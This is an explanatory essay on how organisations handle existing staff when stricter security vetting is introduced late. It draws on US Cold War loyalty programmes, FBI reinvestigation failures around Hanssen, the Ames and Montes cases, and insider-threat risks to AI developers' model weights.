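# Grandfathered staff when personnel vetting is introduced late

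## Who grandfathered staff are and why late vetting is a problem

Grandfathered staff are employees who joined an organisation under a weaker vetting standard and keep their posts and access when a stricter one begins. Vetting uses records, references, interviews or tests to check whether an organisation can trust someone with sensitive access. The most thorough checks usually happen before someone starts work, so an organisation that tightens its vetting late employs both newcomers who passed the new checks and existing staff who passed the old ones or none.

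Governments faced this problem early in the Cold War, and companies that develop advanced AI face it now. A foreign intelligence service may have placed someone in an organisation before stricter checks existed, and applying those checks only to new applicants will not find that person. The organisation has to decide what to do about staff it already trusts, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

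### What each check looks at

Most of the vocabulary comes from the US federal government. Initial vetting takes place before a person gets access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach people who worry about untrustworthy AI systems, Martin and Mercer (2025) write that initial vetting normally covers identity documents, official criminal records, the education and jobs listed on the application, and possibly major debts, psychological vulnerabilities or known ties to hostile parties. Whoever then decides whether to let the applicant in is predicting how that person will behave. The government acknowledges this in its Federal Personnel Vetting Core Doctrine (Federal Register, 2021), which cites the legal principle that judging past conduct "is only an attempt to predict" future behaviour.

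A reinvestigation repeats the background check at a fixed interval to determine whether the person still qualifies. The employee fills in the long security questionnaire again, and investigators look at what has changed. Intervals have varied with the rules and the post. The U.S. Army's *Continuous Evaluation* page gives five years for the most sensitive positions, while Edwards Air Force Base told its staff six years for Top Secret access and ten for Secret. Problems can arise between reinvestigations. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reported that an automated check found an outstanding arrest warrant for attempted murder and assault against a Defense Department employee whose next reinvestigation was five and a half years away.

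Continuous vetting consists of automated checks of that kind. Computers search criminal, financial, travel and other records for new entries about people who already hold access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the system. According to its *Continuous Vetting* page, staff first establish whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing, then investigators gather the facts, and no one decides about the person's access until that is done. The earlier, narrower form was called "continuous evaluation". The Security Executive Agent's *Continuous Evaluation* (2018) defined it as a supplement to reinvestigation rather than a substitute, and barred agencies from acting against anyone on unverified information alone. Continuous vetting does replace periodic reinvestigation. In both forms, an automated search can find only events that are recorded in a database.

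Adjudication means deciding, under written criteria, whether what a check found should end or limit a person's access. The American criteria are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets the rules for clearances. They cover 13 areas of concern, including allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs and the misuse of computers. The adjudicator weighs the whole person, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and how likely it is to happen again. Any remaining doubt counts against the individual.

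These criteria apply equally to a first clearance and a continued one, so on paper long service does not lower the standard. A serving employee's case also raises the questions of whether the person reported the problem unprompted, answered truthfully and sought help, and whether their access should stop while the adjudicator decides. Instead of revocation, the adjudicator can recommend that the person keep their access with a warning or with measures that manage the specific risk.

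### Recruited before hire, turned after hire

Some insiders are already working for a hostile party when they are hired, while others arrive loyal and start working for one later. These two kinds of insider call for different checks, and much of the argument about grandfathered staff depends on which kind an organisation has in mind.

Some of the clearest examples of recruitment before hire come from Cuban intelligence. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 cases for a Defense Department research centre, describes how the Cubans recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, early in her graduate studies in Washington. She then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. In 1985 the two travelled to Cuba for training, including practice polygraph sessions, and then began careers in the civil service. Montes became the top official on Cuba in the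 Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years, until her arrest in 2001. A Cuban officer also recruited Kendall Myers, who taught on contract at the State Department, and his wife. The officer directed Myers to look for a job with access to secrets, and in 1985 he became a State Department analyst with a clearance.

Checks on identity and history could in principle notice such a person, because the incriminating facts already exist when the person applies, but Myers, Velazquez and Montes all still got in. Myers had made illegal trips to Cuba and grown marijuana in his basement, the sort of thing background interviews are meant to bring up. He received a Secret clearance anyway, and later a Top Secret one. Velazquez and Montes had hidden their travel more carefully. They flew to Madrid, collected false passports there and exchanged them for another false pair in Prague,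 so their own passports would have shown a trip to Spain at most.

Vetting on entry could not have caught Jim Nicholson, because he began spying years after he joined. He was a career CIA officer who had started in the 1980s, and he began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, which he blamed on a bitter and costly divorce. In October 1995 he did not pass a routine polygraph test, which led to surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances. He was arrested in November 1996. When an insider turns after being hired, the useful evidence is a change in their circumstances or behaviour, such as new money, new contacts, unexplained journeys or acting differently at work.

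That evidence can be incomplete or misleading too. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at US Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance, had to declare his contacts with foreigners, and he declared his Chinese lover under a masculine version of her name. Money is a weaker signal than one might expect, since 68% of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group (those who began spying from 1990 on) received no payment. Bank records might still show the debts that made somebody vulnerable.

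Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders turn after they join, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. But they also point out that the most capable covert insiders may never be found. An agent with professional training presumably hides better than an employee with a grudge, so the count of known cases probably understates infiltration, though nobody can say by how much.

If they are roughly right, though, the extra danger from grandfathered staff is narrower than it first looks. A newcomer who passes the strictest entry check can turn two years later, just as a veteran can. Exempting veterans mainly adds the chance that someone was hostile from the start, or has debts or foreign ties that the old process didn't ask about. An organisation that worries only about exempted veterans and doesn't monitor anyone after hiring misses the more common problem of staff in either group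 turning after they are hired.

### Four ways to treat serving staff

When a stricter standard arrives, organisations tend to do one of four things with the people already inside, or some mixture of them.

The easiest option is to exempt existing staff and vet only new applicants, which costs nothing and offends nobody. But any agent hired before the checks began can then stay as long as they like, and the gap in vetting closes only as existing staff leave.

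An organisation can instead re-vet everyone at once. This is the only treatment that promptly examines the histories nobody examined before, so it most directly addresses recruitment before hire. But the base rate, meaning the share of checked staff who really are hostile, is almost certainly so tiny that most of the people flagged will be false positives, loyal people who look like a risk. The check is also a little weaker than it would have been before hiring, because an employee's best references are now colleagues, and an agent may have three years of good service to point to. It is also harder to remove a doubtful employee, who has a contract, a team and possibly a lawyer, than to turn down a doubtful applicant.

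Re-vetting staff when their role or access changes spreads the work out and happens when the employee is asking for something. The *TW 2.0 Implementation Strategy* (2022), the plan for the current overhaul of American federal vetting, lists these "upgrades" separately from initial and continuous vetting. Myers came up for this kind of check at least twice, when he moved from contract teaching to a cleared post and again when he went from Secret to Top Secret. But someone who already holds the widest access never needs an upgrade, so the rule never reaches the people who could do the most damage. Access can also widen without any formal change that would trigger a check.

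The last treatment relies on monitoring and limits to access, without fully settling who is loyal. It includes continuous vetting, confidential channels for reporting worries about a colleague, software that flags unusual use of data or blocks bulk copying, and dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. These measures work on both planted and turned insiders, whether new or long-serving. The Core Doctrine in the Federal Register treats vetting as one of several ways to manage the risk from people, alongside insider-threat programmes.

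Martin and Mercer say that access controls are never watertight and that a determined insider can usually find a way round them. Monitoring software has very little to flag when a patient insider reads only what the job requires and remembers it. Myers mostly memorised what he read at work or took notes home, and when he did take a classified document, he brought it back the next morning.

An organisation can vary its treatment of grandfathered staff by grade of post, with the deepest checks for posts where one person could do the most harm.

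### How many people, and in which posts

How much an exemption matters depends partly on how fast the exempted group shrinks. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees when it tightens its vetting. Its headcount then doubles every year, and 10% of staff leave each year regardless of when they joined. After two years, 81% of the original staff (0.9 × 0.9) remain. That is 810 people in a company of 4,000, or about 20%.

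| Years after the change | Total staff | Hired before the change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 810 | 20% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 729 | 9% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 656 | 4% |

An agency of constant size with the same turnover would still have 81% of its old staff after two years and about 35% after ten. Fast growth therefore reduces old staff's share of the workforce much faster than turnover alone does in a stable government department, and a company might be tempted to wait for the problem to shrink.

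That would be a mistake, I think most security officers would agree, for the reason in the third column.

The grandfathered share of staff falls much faster than the number of grandfathered people. Four years on, 656 of the original 1,000 are still there. The assumption that everyone leaves at the same rate is also least reliable for agents, because an agent whose handlers want them in place has a reason to stay that other employees lack.

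The remaining fifth is also unevenly spread across the company. A firm that quadruples in two years needs people to run its new teams, and the obvious candidates are those who were there first. If the 4,000-person company has 200 senior posts, its 810 grandfathered staff outnumber those posts by about four to one, so they could hold every senior post while making up only a fifth of the workforce.

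Access also tends to grow over time, even for people who never get promoted. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees gain new access rights with each move while nobody cancels the old ones. They also keep accumulating knowledge, and those who become active insiders may deliberately try to widen their access. As a result, newcomers undergo the strictest checks despite having the least access, while the people with the oldest and lightest checks often have the most.

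### What a spy would want from an AI developer

A frontier AI developer's most valuable asset is probably its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The company also has the code and methods that produced the weights, and its staff know much of this from memory.

Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) described two ways a state might get at such things from within, which match the distinction above: spies who pose as employees, and employees whose authoritarian home governments pressure them into spying. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still has to build the hardware, whereas AI is code that a thief can put to new use fairly quickly. A thief would still need computers to run a large model, but a state that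 can plant an employee can probably find those. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advises companies on the subject, said that some smaller companies "just haven't thought about it at all".

When a developer introduces vetting late, new checks can limit who has access to the weights from then on, but no form of vetting can recover a copy that has already been taken or make a dismissed employee forget what they know. Ten of the people in Herbig's study spied after they had lost their access, using classified information they remembered. Nicholson did so from prison. A decade after his arrest, he was sending the Russians what he still knew, using his son as a courier, and they paid $47,000 for it.

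## 1946 to 1956: vetting people already inside government

The United States government faced this problem on a large scale just after the Second World War, because it had hired quickly during the war and checked many recruits only lightly. Over the next decade it vetted serving staff again, first in the atomic weapons programme and then across the whole civil service.

### The people who had built the bomb

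The Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that built the atomic bomb, handed its plants and laboratories to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, at midnight on 31 December 1946. That month the District employed more than 5,000 people directly, and its contractors employed more than 50,000 to run its installations, according to the commission's first report to Congress (1947). The army had decided under wartime rules which of these workers could see secrets.

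Congress had meanwhile set a stricter rule in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which barred the Commission, except in emergencies, from employing anyone until the FBI had investigated and reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Contractors had to agree in writing not to give anyone access to "restricted data" (secret information about atomic weapons, fissionable material and atomic power) until the FBI had reported and the Commission had decided that access was safe.

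Applying the investigation requirement to everyone on the first day would have left the plants without staff, so Congress made an exception for existing staff. Until the investigations were finished, the Commission could employ anyone the District had employed, and anyone the District had allowed to see restricted data could keep seeing it. This interim access (access while a check is pending) was generous, because the clause contained no deadline and no extra safeguards.

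The FBI investigated most new applicants before it turned to staff with wartime clearances. By July 1947 it had investigated some 6,500 applicants but only about 1,500 of the people with wartime clearances, according to the Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947). Total employment on the Commission's projects was 41,513 at the end of May. This order made administrative sense because applicants could not start until the FBI had finished, while wartime staff were already working. But it was the wrong order for security, because the people who already knew how to make a bomb could wait longest for their check.

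Investigations then sped up considerably. By February 1948, when the *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* came out, the FBI had completed more than 40,000 full background investigations. That total is close to the size of the whole workforce, but the Commission did not separate applicants from wartime staff, so it is unclear how many of the wartime staff the FBI had investigated.

At least one prominent case took longer. The Atomic Energy Commission's minutes record that Edward Condon, the physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, needed a new investigation because his bureau still did limited work for the Commission. In July 1948, a year and a half after the handover and after two FBI investigations, the commissioners announced that they had "no question whatever" about his loyalty, according to Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948).

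The Atomic Energy Commission did not give the number of people it refused in the security sections of either semiannual report. This is a serious gap, because it leaves unclear how many people the exercise removed and whether any of them was a spy. At the end of 1947 the Commission was setting up a five-member board under Owen Roberts, a former Supreme Court justice, to provide for reviews of its decisions and recommend clearer criteria for ineligibility. The FBI had therefore delivered tens of thousands of reports before the Commission had finished working out how to judge them.

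The re-check also covered only people who were "still employed", and anyone who had left took their knowledge with them. Employment seems to have fallen by more than 10,000 between December 1946 and May 1947, though the two counts may not cover quite the same people. The Commission also had no complete list of the classified documents it had inherited. It started an inventory in July 1947 and by the end of the year had covered about three quarters of its 450,000 technical and scientific reports. Without a complete list, it would have struggled to tell whether a wartime employee had taken any of them.

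It had more success reducing the number of people who had to be trusted. Managers scheduled secret work to begin after the ordinary building work had finished, so that fewer construction workers needed access.

### Truman's loyalty programme

Most of the civil service had even weaker entry checks. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) explains why. It is a master's paper by one of the Atomic Energy Commission's security officers and relies heavily on a 1972 congressional report. Since 1939 the law had barred from federal jobs anyone who belonged to an organisation that advocated overthrowing the government, but the Civil Service Commission, which ran federal hiring, could not investigate a large share of applicants. Departments therefore relied almost entirely on new employees signing an oath and an affidavit, which a spy would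 have signed willingly.

A wartime attempt to check serving staff had gone badly. In 1941 Congress gave the FBI $100,000 to investigate federal employees who belonged to subversive organisations or advocated overthrowing the government. Several thousand complaints led to 36 dismissals, and a committee of officials called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended". Wulf suggests that departments were unprepared for such cases and did not regard most communist-front organisations as subversive. The count may also have been low because there were very few disloyal employees to find.

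Truman appointed a commission to look at the problem again in November 1946. On 21 March 1947 he signed Executive Order 9835, which created the first comprehensive peacetime loyalty programme in the United States.

The order set different checks for applicants and serving employees. For an applicant, investigators had to consult the files of the FBI, the Civil Service Commission, military intelligence and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, as well as local police, schools, former employers and references. For serving employees, each department sent a list of names to the FBI, and the FBI compared the names with its records of people against whom it held substantial evidence. When a name matched, the head of the department decided how much further to investigate.

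A name check was probably the only practical way to cover two million people. But a serving employee who had never come to the FBI's attention could pass without answering any questions. This made the check a poor way to find agents who had been recruited before the government hired them. An agent whose handlers had kept them away from the Communist Party would probably have had no file to match.

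An employee charged with disloyalty was entitled to written notice and a hearing before at least three officials of their own department. The employee could bring a lawyer and call witnesses. If the officials recommended removal, the employee could appeal to the head of the department, and then to a Loyalty Review Board in the Civil Service Commission, whose recommendation was advisory. The department could suspend the employee in the meantime.

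Departments only had to state the charges as fully as they thought security allowed, and the FBI could keep its informants' names secret, so an employee might have to answer an accusation without knowing who had made it. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), a case about an engineer at a private firm, the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Defense Department to deny contractors' staff the chance to confront and cross-examine witnesses. According to Wulf, the Atomic Energy Commission later became the first agency to let employees demand to confront their accusers, with very limited exceptions.

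Under the original standard, a board could recommend removal only if there were "reasonable grounds" for believing the person disloyal. Officials took this to require an actual finding of disloyalty. In April 1951, Truman loosened the standard with *Executive Order 10241*, which allowed removal if there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person." An employee with an ambiguous file, whom a board would have kept in 1950, could lose their job in 1952 without having done anything new.

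A board could consider espionage, sabotage, and membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, any organisation that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* notes that past involvement in protests or strikes could be enough to start an investigation.

### What the loyalty boards found

Tom Clark, Truman's Attorney General, gave the first large count. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reported his announcement that 2,110,521 employees were loyal beyond question and that 6,344, about 0.3%, had needed further FBI investigation. Of these, 883 had resigned rather than face a hearing, and another 44 shared a name with a suspect who did not work for the government. Loyalty boards had acted on 1,092 cases and found 59 people disloyal.

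Later counts are larger. By the end of April 1951, the government had dismissed 308 employees for disloyalty and another 3,103 had resigned while under investigation, according to *Loyalty Boards in U.S.* (1951), a report from Washington in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Wulf counts 26,236 people, including applicants, referred to loyalty boards over the programme's whole life, from 1947 to 1953. Of these, 18,279 had either been cleared or were still waiting for the boards to reach their cases when the programme ended, and the army dealt with 569 under separate laws.

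| Count | Left or withdrew before a decision | Found disloyal, dismissed or refused a job |
|---|---|---|
| Time, early in the programme | 883 | 59 |
| The Press, to April 1951 | 3,103 | 308 |
| Wulf, 1947 to 1953, applicants included | 6,828 | 560 |

These counts do not measure the number of spies, because a board could find someone disloyal for the organisations they sympathised with, without any evidence that they had passed on a secret. Even if all 59 people in Clark's count had been foreign agents, which seems very unlikely, they would have been about one in 36,000 of the employees checked. The true proportion of agents is unknown because a name check could not detect those who had no file.

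In every row of the table, at least ten people left or withdrew for each one removed or refused. These departures are the hardest cases to interpret, because a spy would have good reason to resign before a hearing, but so would a loyal employee who had joined a suspect club in 1937 and could not face months of suspension and a lawyer's bill. In 51 cases over five years, the employee left before the State Department's loyalty board had reached a decision. The board had already voted charges and a hearing in at least 20 of them, and it could not say how many would have ended in a finding of disloyalty. Resignation ends a person's access, but the employer still does not know whether the person was a spy, and so whether it needs to look for stolen secrets or accomplices.

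The programme's defenders had a reasonable case, because the government had let in large numbers of people on the basis of a signature. Truman's commission argued, in a passage quoted by the Truman Library, that some of the conditions it had heard about "cannot be remedied by mere changes in techniques". About 99.7% of the employees in Clark's count passed without further investigation, and boards found disloyalty in only about one in twenty of the cases they had acted on. The order stated that the overwhelming majority of employees were loyal and deserved protection from unfounded accusations.

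The hearings also had a lasting benefit. In an archival study for the *Stanford Law Review*, Handler (2026) argues that the programme, surprisingly, expanded government workers' procedural rights. The Loyalty Review Board developed formal rules on evidence, notice and counsel, and the courts extended the new doctrines of administrative law to federal employment. These rights did little for employees who had resigned rather than use them, but they helped those who stayed to contest their cases.

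### Eisenhower's wider test

A loyalty test can miss employees who are loyal but might still leak secrets, such as those who drink heavily and talk freely or those whom a foreign service could blackmail. Congress had responded to this problem in 1950 with a law that let the heads of certain sensitive agencies suspend and dismiss staff, without outside review, in the interest of national security. That left the government with overlapping programmes for loyalty, security and general suitability. Truman decided to merge them, and Eisenhower did so in April 1953 with *Executive Order 10450* (1953).

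Under this order, an agency could keep an employee only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". This moved the burden of proof again, since in 1947 a board had to find grounds for believing someone disloyal. The relevant facts included dishonesty, drunkenness, drug addiction, serious mental illness, "sexual perversion" and anything that might expose the person to pressure.

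The order sensibly tied the depth of an investigation to how much harm the holder of a post could do, an early version of access tiers. A post whose holder could do material harm to national security counted as "sensitive" and required a full field investigation, which went beyond files and written inquiries. People already in such posts could stay in them during the investigation.

Departments also had to review the file of anyone who had undergone a full investigation under Truman's programme, and decide the case again unless they had already applied a comparable standard. An employee who won a loyalty case in 1949 could therefore have to defend the same associations under a stricter test in 1953.

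Employees also had less protection. Eisenhower's order eliminated the Loyalty Review Board, which by then consisted of twenty leading lawyers. *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956), in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, complained about this and objected that the programme put the stigma of "security risk" on people guilty of nothing worse than casual acquaintance with someone of doubtful loyalty.

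Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse* printed part of one hearing. A board member asked a suspended employee whether she would tell her supervisor if her brother were connected with certain organisations. The employee asked whether that would be part of her duties, then said she didn't know what she would do. She added that she would certainly report him if she knew he was going to commit sabotage. The agency dismissed her nearly a year after suspending her.

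The large numbers of removals the government claimed were misleading. The Civil Service Commission reported that 8,008 "security risks" had left federal employment, but 5,912 of those cases, almost three quarters, had nothing to do with loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*. The administration presented the totals as proof that it was getting rid of communists, so anyone on the list could look like a traitor. A Senate committee blamed the mixing of loyalty, security and suitability for "endless confusion", Wulf writes. A bipartisan commission under Lloyd Wright, a former president of the American Bar Association, later concluded that most of the reported security removals were ordinary suitability cases handled under normal civil service procedures. It also found that the programme had caused fear and unrest among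 employees.

Federal agencies dismissed thousands of gay and bisexual employees as security risks during the 1950s and 1960s, according to OutHistory's *U.S. President Truman Creates Loyalty-Security Program*. OutHistory traces the dismissals to Truman's order, but the 1947 criteria did not mention sexual conduct, which became an explicit ground for dismissal only under Eisenhower's order. The security argument was that a foreign service could blackmail someone with a secret. But dismissing people whose secret was discovered made the threat of exposure much stronger, and it gave employees a strong reason to hide approaches from foreign agents.

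The most famous employee to lose his access through re-vetting was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had played a key part in developing the bomb. In 1948 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. By 1954 the commission had cut off his access, and it decided that year not to restore it. The commissioners pointed out that the 1946 Act required them to judge character and associations as well as loyalty, so they could refuse him without finding him disloyal. Wulf treats the case as a fight over military policy in which the losing side also lost its access, and sees no question of sabotage or subversion in it. Any employer that re-vets senior staff risks cutting off people's access over policy disputes, because those with the most access often also hold opinions their superiors don't want to hear.

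Officials had warned before 1953 that a national security test should apply only to sensitive positions. Eisenhower's order applied it to every civilian job in the government, so a clerk with no access to secrets had to meet the same standard as someone who handled war plans. The Supreme Court's June 1956 decision in *Cole v. Young* confined the programme to sensitive positions.

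## 1956 to 2001: periodic reinvestigation and the staff it exempted

The loyalty and security reviews of the 1940s and 1950s examined serving staff once, or twice if the standard changed. Periodic reinvestigation made the checks routine. Rechecking everyone with access to secrets every five years should bring the whole workforce up to a tightened standard within five years, without singling out longer-serving staff, but only if the repeat check is as demanding as the new entry check. At the FBI, the repeat check was less demanding.

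*A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) gives the fullest public account of how the FBI's system worked. It is the report of the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, usually known as the Webster Commission after its chairman, William Webster, who had run both the FBI and the CIA. The Attorney General set up the commission in March 2001, a few weeks after the FBI arrested one of its own supervisors, Robert Hanssen, for spying for Moscow.

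### How a reinvestigation worked

Every FBI employee held a Top Secret clearance and was due for reinvestigation every five years. The employee filled in a standard form, which asked only a few questions about money. A security assistant at headquarters then decided how much investigation the case needed (called "scoping") and sent requests to the field offices. Staff there searched local records, such as police and court files, and interviewed the employee. Meanwhile, investigators from a contract service, mostly retired FBI agents, interviewed supervisors, colleagues and other references. A specialist at headquarters then applied the adjudication guidelines to the reports and decided whether the employee should keep the clearance.

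These investigations covered only the period since the previous one. That saves work when the previous check was sound, but it does little to catch problems that a weak check missed. If a foreign service recruited someone before they were hired, the most incriminating events happened before the period under investigation.

Until the mid-1990s the FBI did even less. An inspection in 1994 found that it reinvestigated staff only by checking their files, local records and credit reports, which fell short of the standard for intelligence agencies. An agent who joined in the 1970s may therefore have served well over a decade before anyone had to interview their colleagues about them.

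The fuller investigations that followed could still be superficial. The contract service gave its roughly 1,700 investigators a manual and a four-hour orientation. Each worked from an order listing whom to interview, and needed approval to add anyone else. They often did not see the employee's application or the record of the employee's own interview, so they could not easily spot a contradiction. They had to cover nine topics with the initials CARLABFAD, ranging from character and associates to alcohol and drugs. Some former agents just asked serving agents whether a colleague was "CARLABFAD". The specialists who made the final decision had no investigative experience, and some only checked that the reports mentioned every topic.

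Even thorough checks happen infrequently. If an employee begins spying at a random point in a five-year cycle and continues for two years, the chance that a reinvestigation falls within those two years is 2/5, or 40%. If delays stretch the cycle to seven years, the chance drops to 2/7, or about 29%. These figures are only the chance that a check takes place during the spying, not the chance that it would find anything.

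Delays were common, particularly for contractors. The FBI had no system for tracking when its contractors were due for reinvestigation, and it missed many of these checks completely. Executive Order 12968 gave agencies 180 days to finish investigating anyone working on an interim clearance. Until shortly before the Webster Commission reported, most of the FBI's contractor investigations overran that limit, and about half of the contractors left before their investigations were complete. Quality was also a problem at the Defense Department, where the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 1999 that 92% of the security investigations in the period it studied were deficient.

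### Hanssen and the polygraph rule of 1994

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 and began spying for the Soviet Union in 1979, soon after he moved to a New York squad that worked against Soviet intelligence. He walked into the office of a company run by a Soviet military intelligence officer and left a document. He stopped in 1981, when he was transferred to Washington, and told his wife, his priest and his lawyer what he had done. He spied again from October 1985 until December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, and started a third time in October 1999. The FBI arrested him at a drop site on 18 February 2001. He had handed over some 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes of secrets for about $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

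In 1994 Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, introduced polygraph tests for applicants but did not require them for agents already on duty. When the FBI arrested Hanssen, most employees who had joined before 1994, including him, had never taken one. Because the rule depended on when people were hired, an applicant for a support job had to take the test, but a supervisor who knew the identities of American sources in Moscow did not.

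The exemption was only part of the problem. In the mid-1980s the FBI had begun to require polygraph tests for agents in sensitive positions, a rule that might have covered Hanssen, but it enforced the rule rarely and selectively. Hanssen spent most of his career in the division that handled counterintelligence, arguably as sensitive a position as any. In some ways an unenforced rule is worse than an open exemption, since managers may assume that somebody has tested the people it covers.

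Nobody can say whether a test would have exposed him. Critics dispute the scientific validity of polygraph screening, and the Webster Commission thought its main value lay in deterring people and getting them to talk. A test when he joined in 1976 would certainly have been useless, because he had nothing to hide then. Only repeated tests of serving staff could have exposed him, and the 1994 reform did not include them.

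Hanssen did go through a reinvestigation in 1996, and it produced several leads. A supervisor told the investigator that Hanssen was in the "doghouse" with an assistant director over something to do with a foreign intelligence service, but the investigator did not ask what it was. A colleague called Hanssen a "maverick", and another reference mentioned that he was friends with a Soviet defector, but the investigation did not cover his foreign contacts. Nobody tried to resolve the conflicting accounts of his finances either. Two people said that his children were at college on scholarships, one said that his wife's wealthy family helped out, and a fourth said that he had money troubles.

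Hindsight makes the 1996 investigation of Hanssen easier to criticize. Many loyal people are mavericks who annoy an assistant director, and Hanssen was not in touch with the Russians that year. If his previous check had been five years earlier, the investigation would have reached back only to about the time he broke off contact. His finances were still worth investigating. Hanssen told the commission's staff that the only thing that might have uncovered him was "a complete investigation of my financial positions and deposits to bank accounts."

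Other warnings came up outside the reinvestigation. In 1992 Hanssen broke into the computer of the head of the FBI's Soviet intelligence section and copied a classified document, supposedly to show how weak the security was. Later, while he was working at the State Department, a password-breaking program turned up on his computer. He said he had needed it to install a colour printer, and the FBI did not discipline him. In 1993 he approached a Russian officer in a garage, and the Russian government complained about the approach, which it attributed to a disaffected FBI agent. The FBI opened a case, which Hanssen followed on the bureau's database.

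He also regularly searched that database for his own name, to see whether he was under investigation. The Webster Commission thought an audit of computer use would surely have flagged this. It also found that the FBI had no way to identify people who committed several security violations, even when these formed a pattern. A reinvestigation every five years is a poor substitute for tracking violations, because it relies on an interviewer to happen to ask the right colleague about the right incident.

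### What the Webster Commission recommended

The commission aimed to reduce the harm a spy could do and the time it took to catch one, because it accepted that it could not eliminate spying. It wanted one Office of Security, under a senior executive who reported to the director, to take over work then spread across eight headquarters divisions and 56 field offices. It also wanted trained adjudicators, investigators who followed up leads, and much tighter limits on who could read what. Every FBI employee had a Top Secret clearance, so the clearance did not limit secrets to the people who needed them.

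The commission proposed that all staff file financial disclosures and that a specialist unit analyse them. Executive Order 12968 already provided for disclosure by certain employees with access to secrets, but the FBI required it only of senior staff. Hanssen claimed that he would have asked the FBI's employee assistance programme for advice about his debts if he had been sure it was confidential, though he had good reason to present himself as a man who only needed help. The commission also recommended more confidential financial advice, which costs little compared with the damage he did.

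Under the commission's polygraph proposal, applicants would continue to take the "full-scope" test, which covers a wide range of personal matters. Serving employees with access to the most restricted intelligence would take a narrower counterintelligence test as part of their reinvestigations. The commission chose this group because they could do the most harm and because testing fewer people would produce fewer false positives. It also said that nobody should lose a job or a clearance on a polygraph result alone. Serving staff would thus keep a partial exemption, but it would depend on their access and no longer on when the FBI had hired them.

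The FBI had started to act before the commission reported. After Hanssen's arrest, Freeh ordered polygraph tests for the "top 500 managers", with questions about contacts with foreign intelligence services and leaks of classified information. The tests were finished quickly and left four unresolved cases for investigation. Shortly before the commission published its findings, Police1, a news site for police officers, carried a report in which Robert Mueller, Freeh's successor, put the number tested at about 700. He was "heartened" that less than 1%, or at most six people, had raised issues requiring further investigation. This result could mean that there were no other spies among the managers or that the test had missed one.

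The FBI also added polygraph tests to reinvestigations and set up a unit to analyse the difficult cases. By April 2002 it had a Security Division. The division's head, Senser (2002), told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Enhancements to the FBI's Internal Security* that he was working to "transform our internal security operation". His division then asked RAND, a research organisation, for an outside assessment.

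A later review by the Justice Department's inspector general described Hanssen as an employee whom many considered "mediocre" and who had never had to file a financial disclosure statement, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). The inspector general concluded that he had escaped detection because of long-standing problems in the FBI's counterintelligence programme and internal security, not because he was a "master spy". This makes the exemption harder to defend, since ordinary checks might have had a fair chance of catching someone who was not especially careful.

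### Ames, Montes and the limits of checking again

The CIA had used polygraph screening since 1948, yet it employed Aldrich Ames for nine years while he was spying. Ames, a counterintelligence officer, walked into the Soviet Embassy in Washington in April 1985 and offered to sell secrets. He betrayed more than a hundred operations and more than thirty people spying for Western services. His managers had expressed doubts about his trustworthiness, but he still received wider computer access, which to his surprise included files on double agents.

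CIA investigators uncovered Ames through his finances. They found three reports that banks had filed on his large cash transactions, then used a legal power reserved for espionage investigations to obtain his bank, credit card and loan records. These showed large cash payments for a car, a house and home improvements, and the investigators traced $1.3 million that no source of income they knew of could explain. The FBI opened its own investigation based on these findings. The CIA's search went much deeper than a credit report or a few questions on a form, and it would be hard to repeat for every employee.

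The CIA tried to build a lighter check for all its staff. It created a Financial Investigations Branch in 1994 and made every employee file annual disclosures, mostly electronically. A computer flagged disclosures that crossed certain thresholds, and analysts looked for an innocent explanation before anyone interviewed the employee. By 2002 the CIA also aimed to polygraph its staff and anyone with the most sensitive access at least every five years, and to polygraph everyone else it covered every ten years.

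The CIA had good reason to look harder at its staff after Ames, but its tougher polygraph programme went badly at first. The tests produced several hundred unresolved results, known as the "A to Z cases", which the CIA passed to its counterintelligence centre and eventually to the FBI. The CIA had no quick way to clear the officers involved, and some cases stayed open for years. Meanwhile the officers missed assignments and promotions, and their colleagues called them "ghosts". The Webster Commission described the effect on morale as "devastating". Investigators finally closed all but a few of the cases as unrelated to counterintelligence.

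Ana Montes, Cuba's agent in the Defense Intelligence Agency, was harder to detect through reinvestigation than Ames or Hanssen, because Cuba recruited her before the agency hired her. A five-year cycle would have meant about three reinvestigations during her 17 years of spying, but investigators would have had no reason to re-examine the trip she made as a student. They would also have had no change of loyalty to notice, since she was a Cuban agent throughout. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, earlier than planned, because it feared she would tell Havana how the United States meant to respond to the 11 September attacks.

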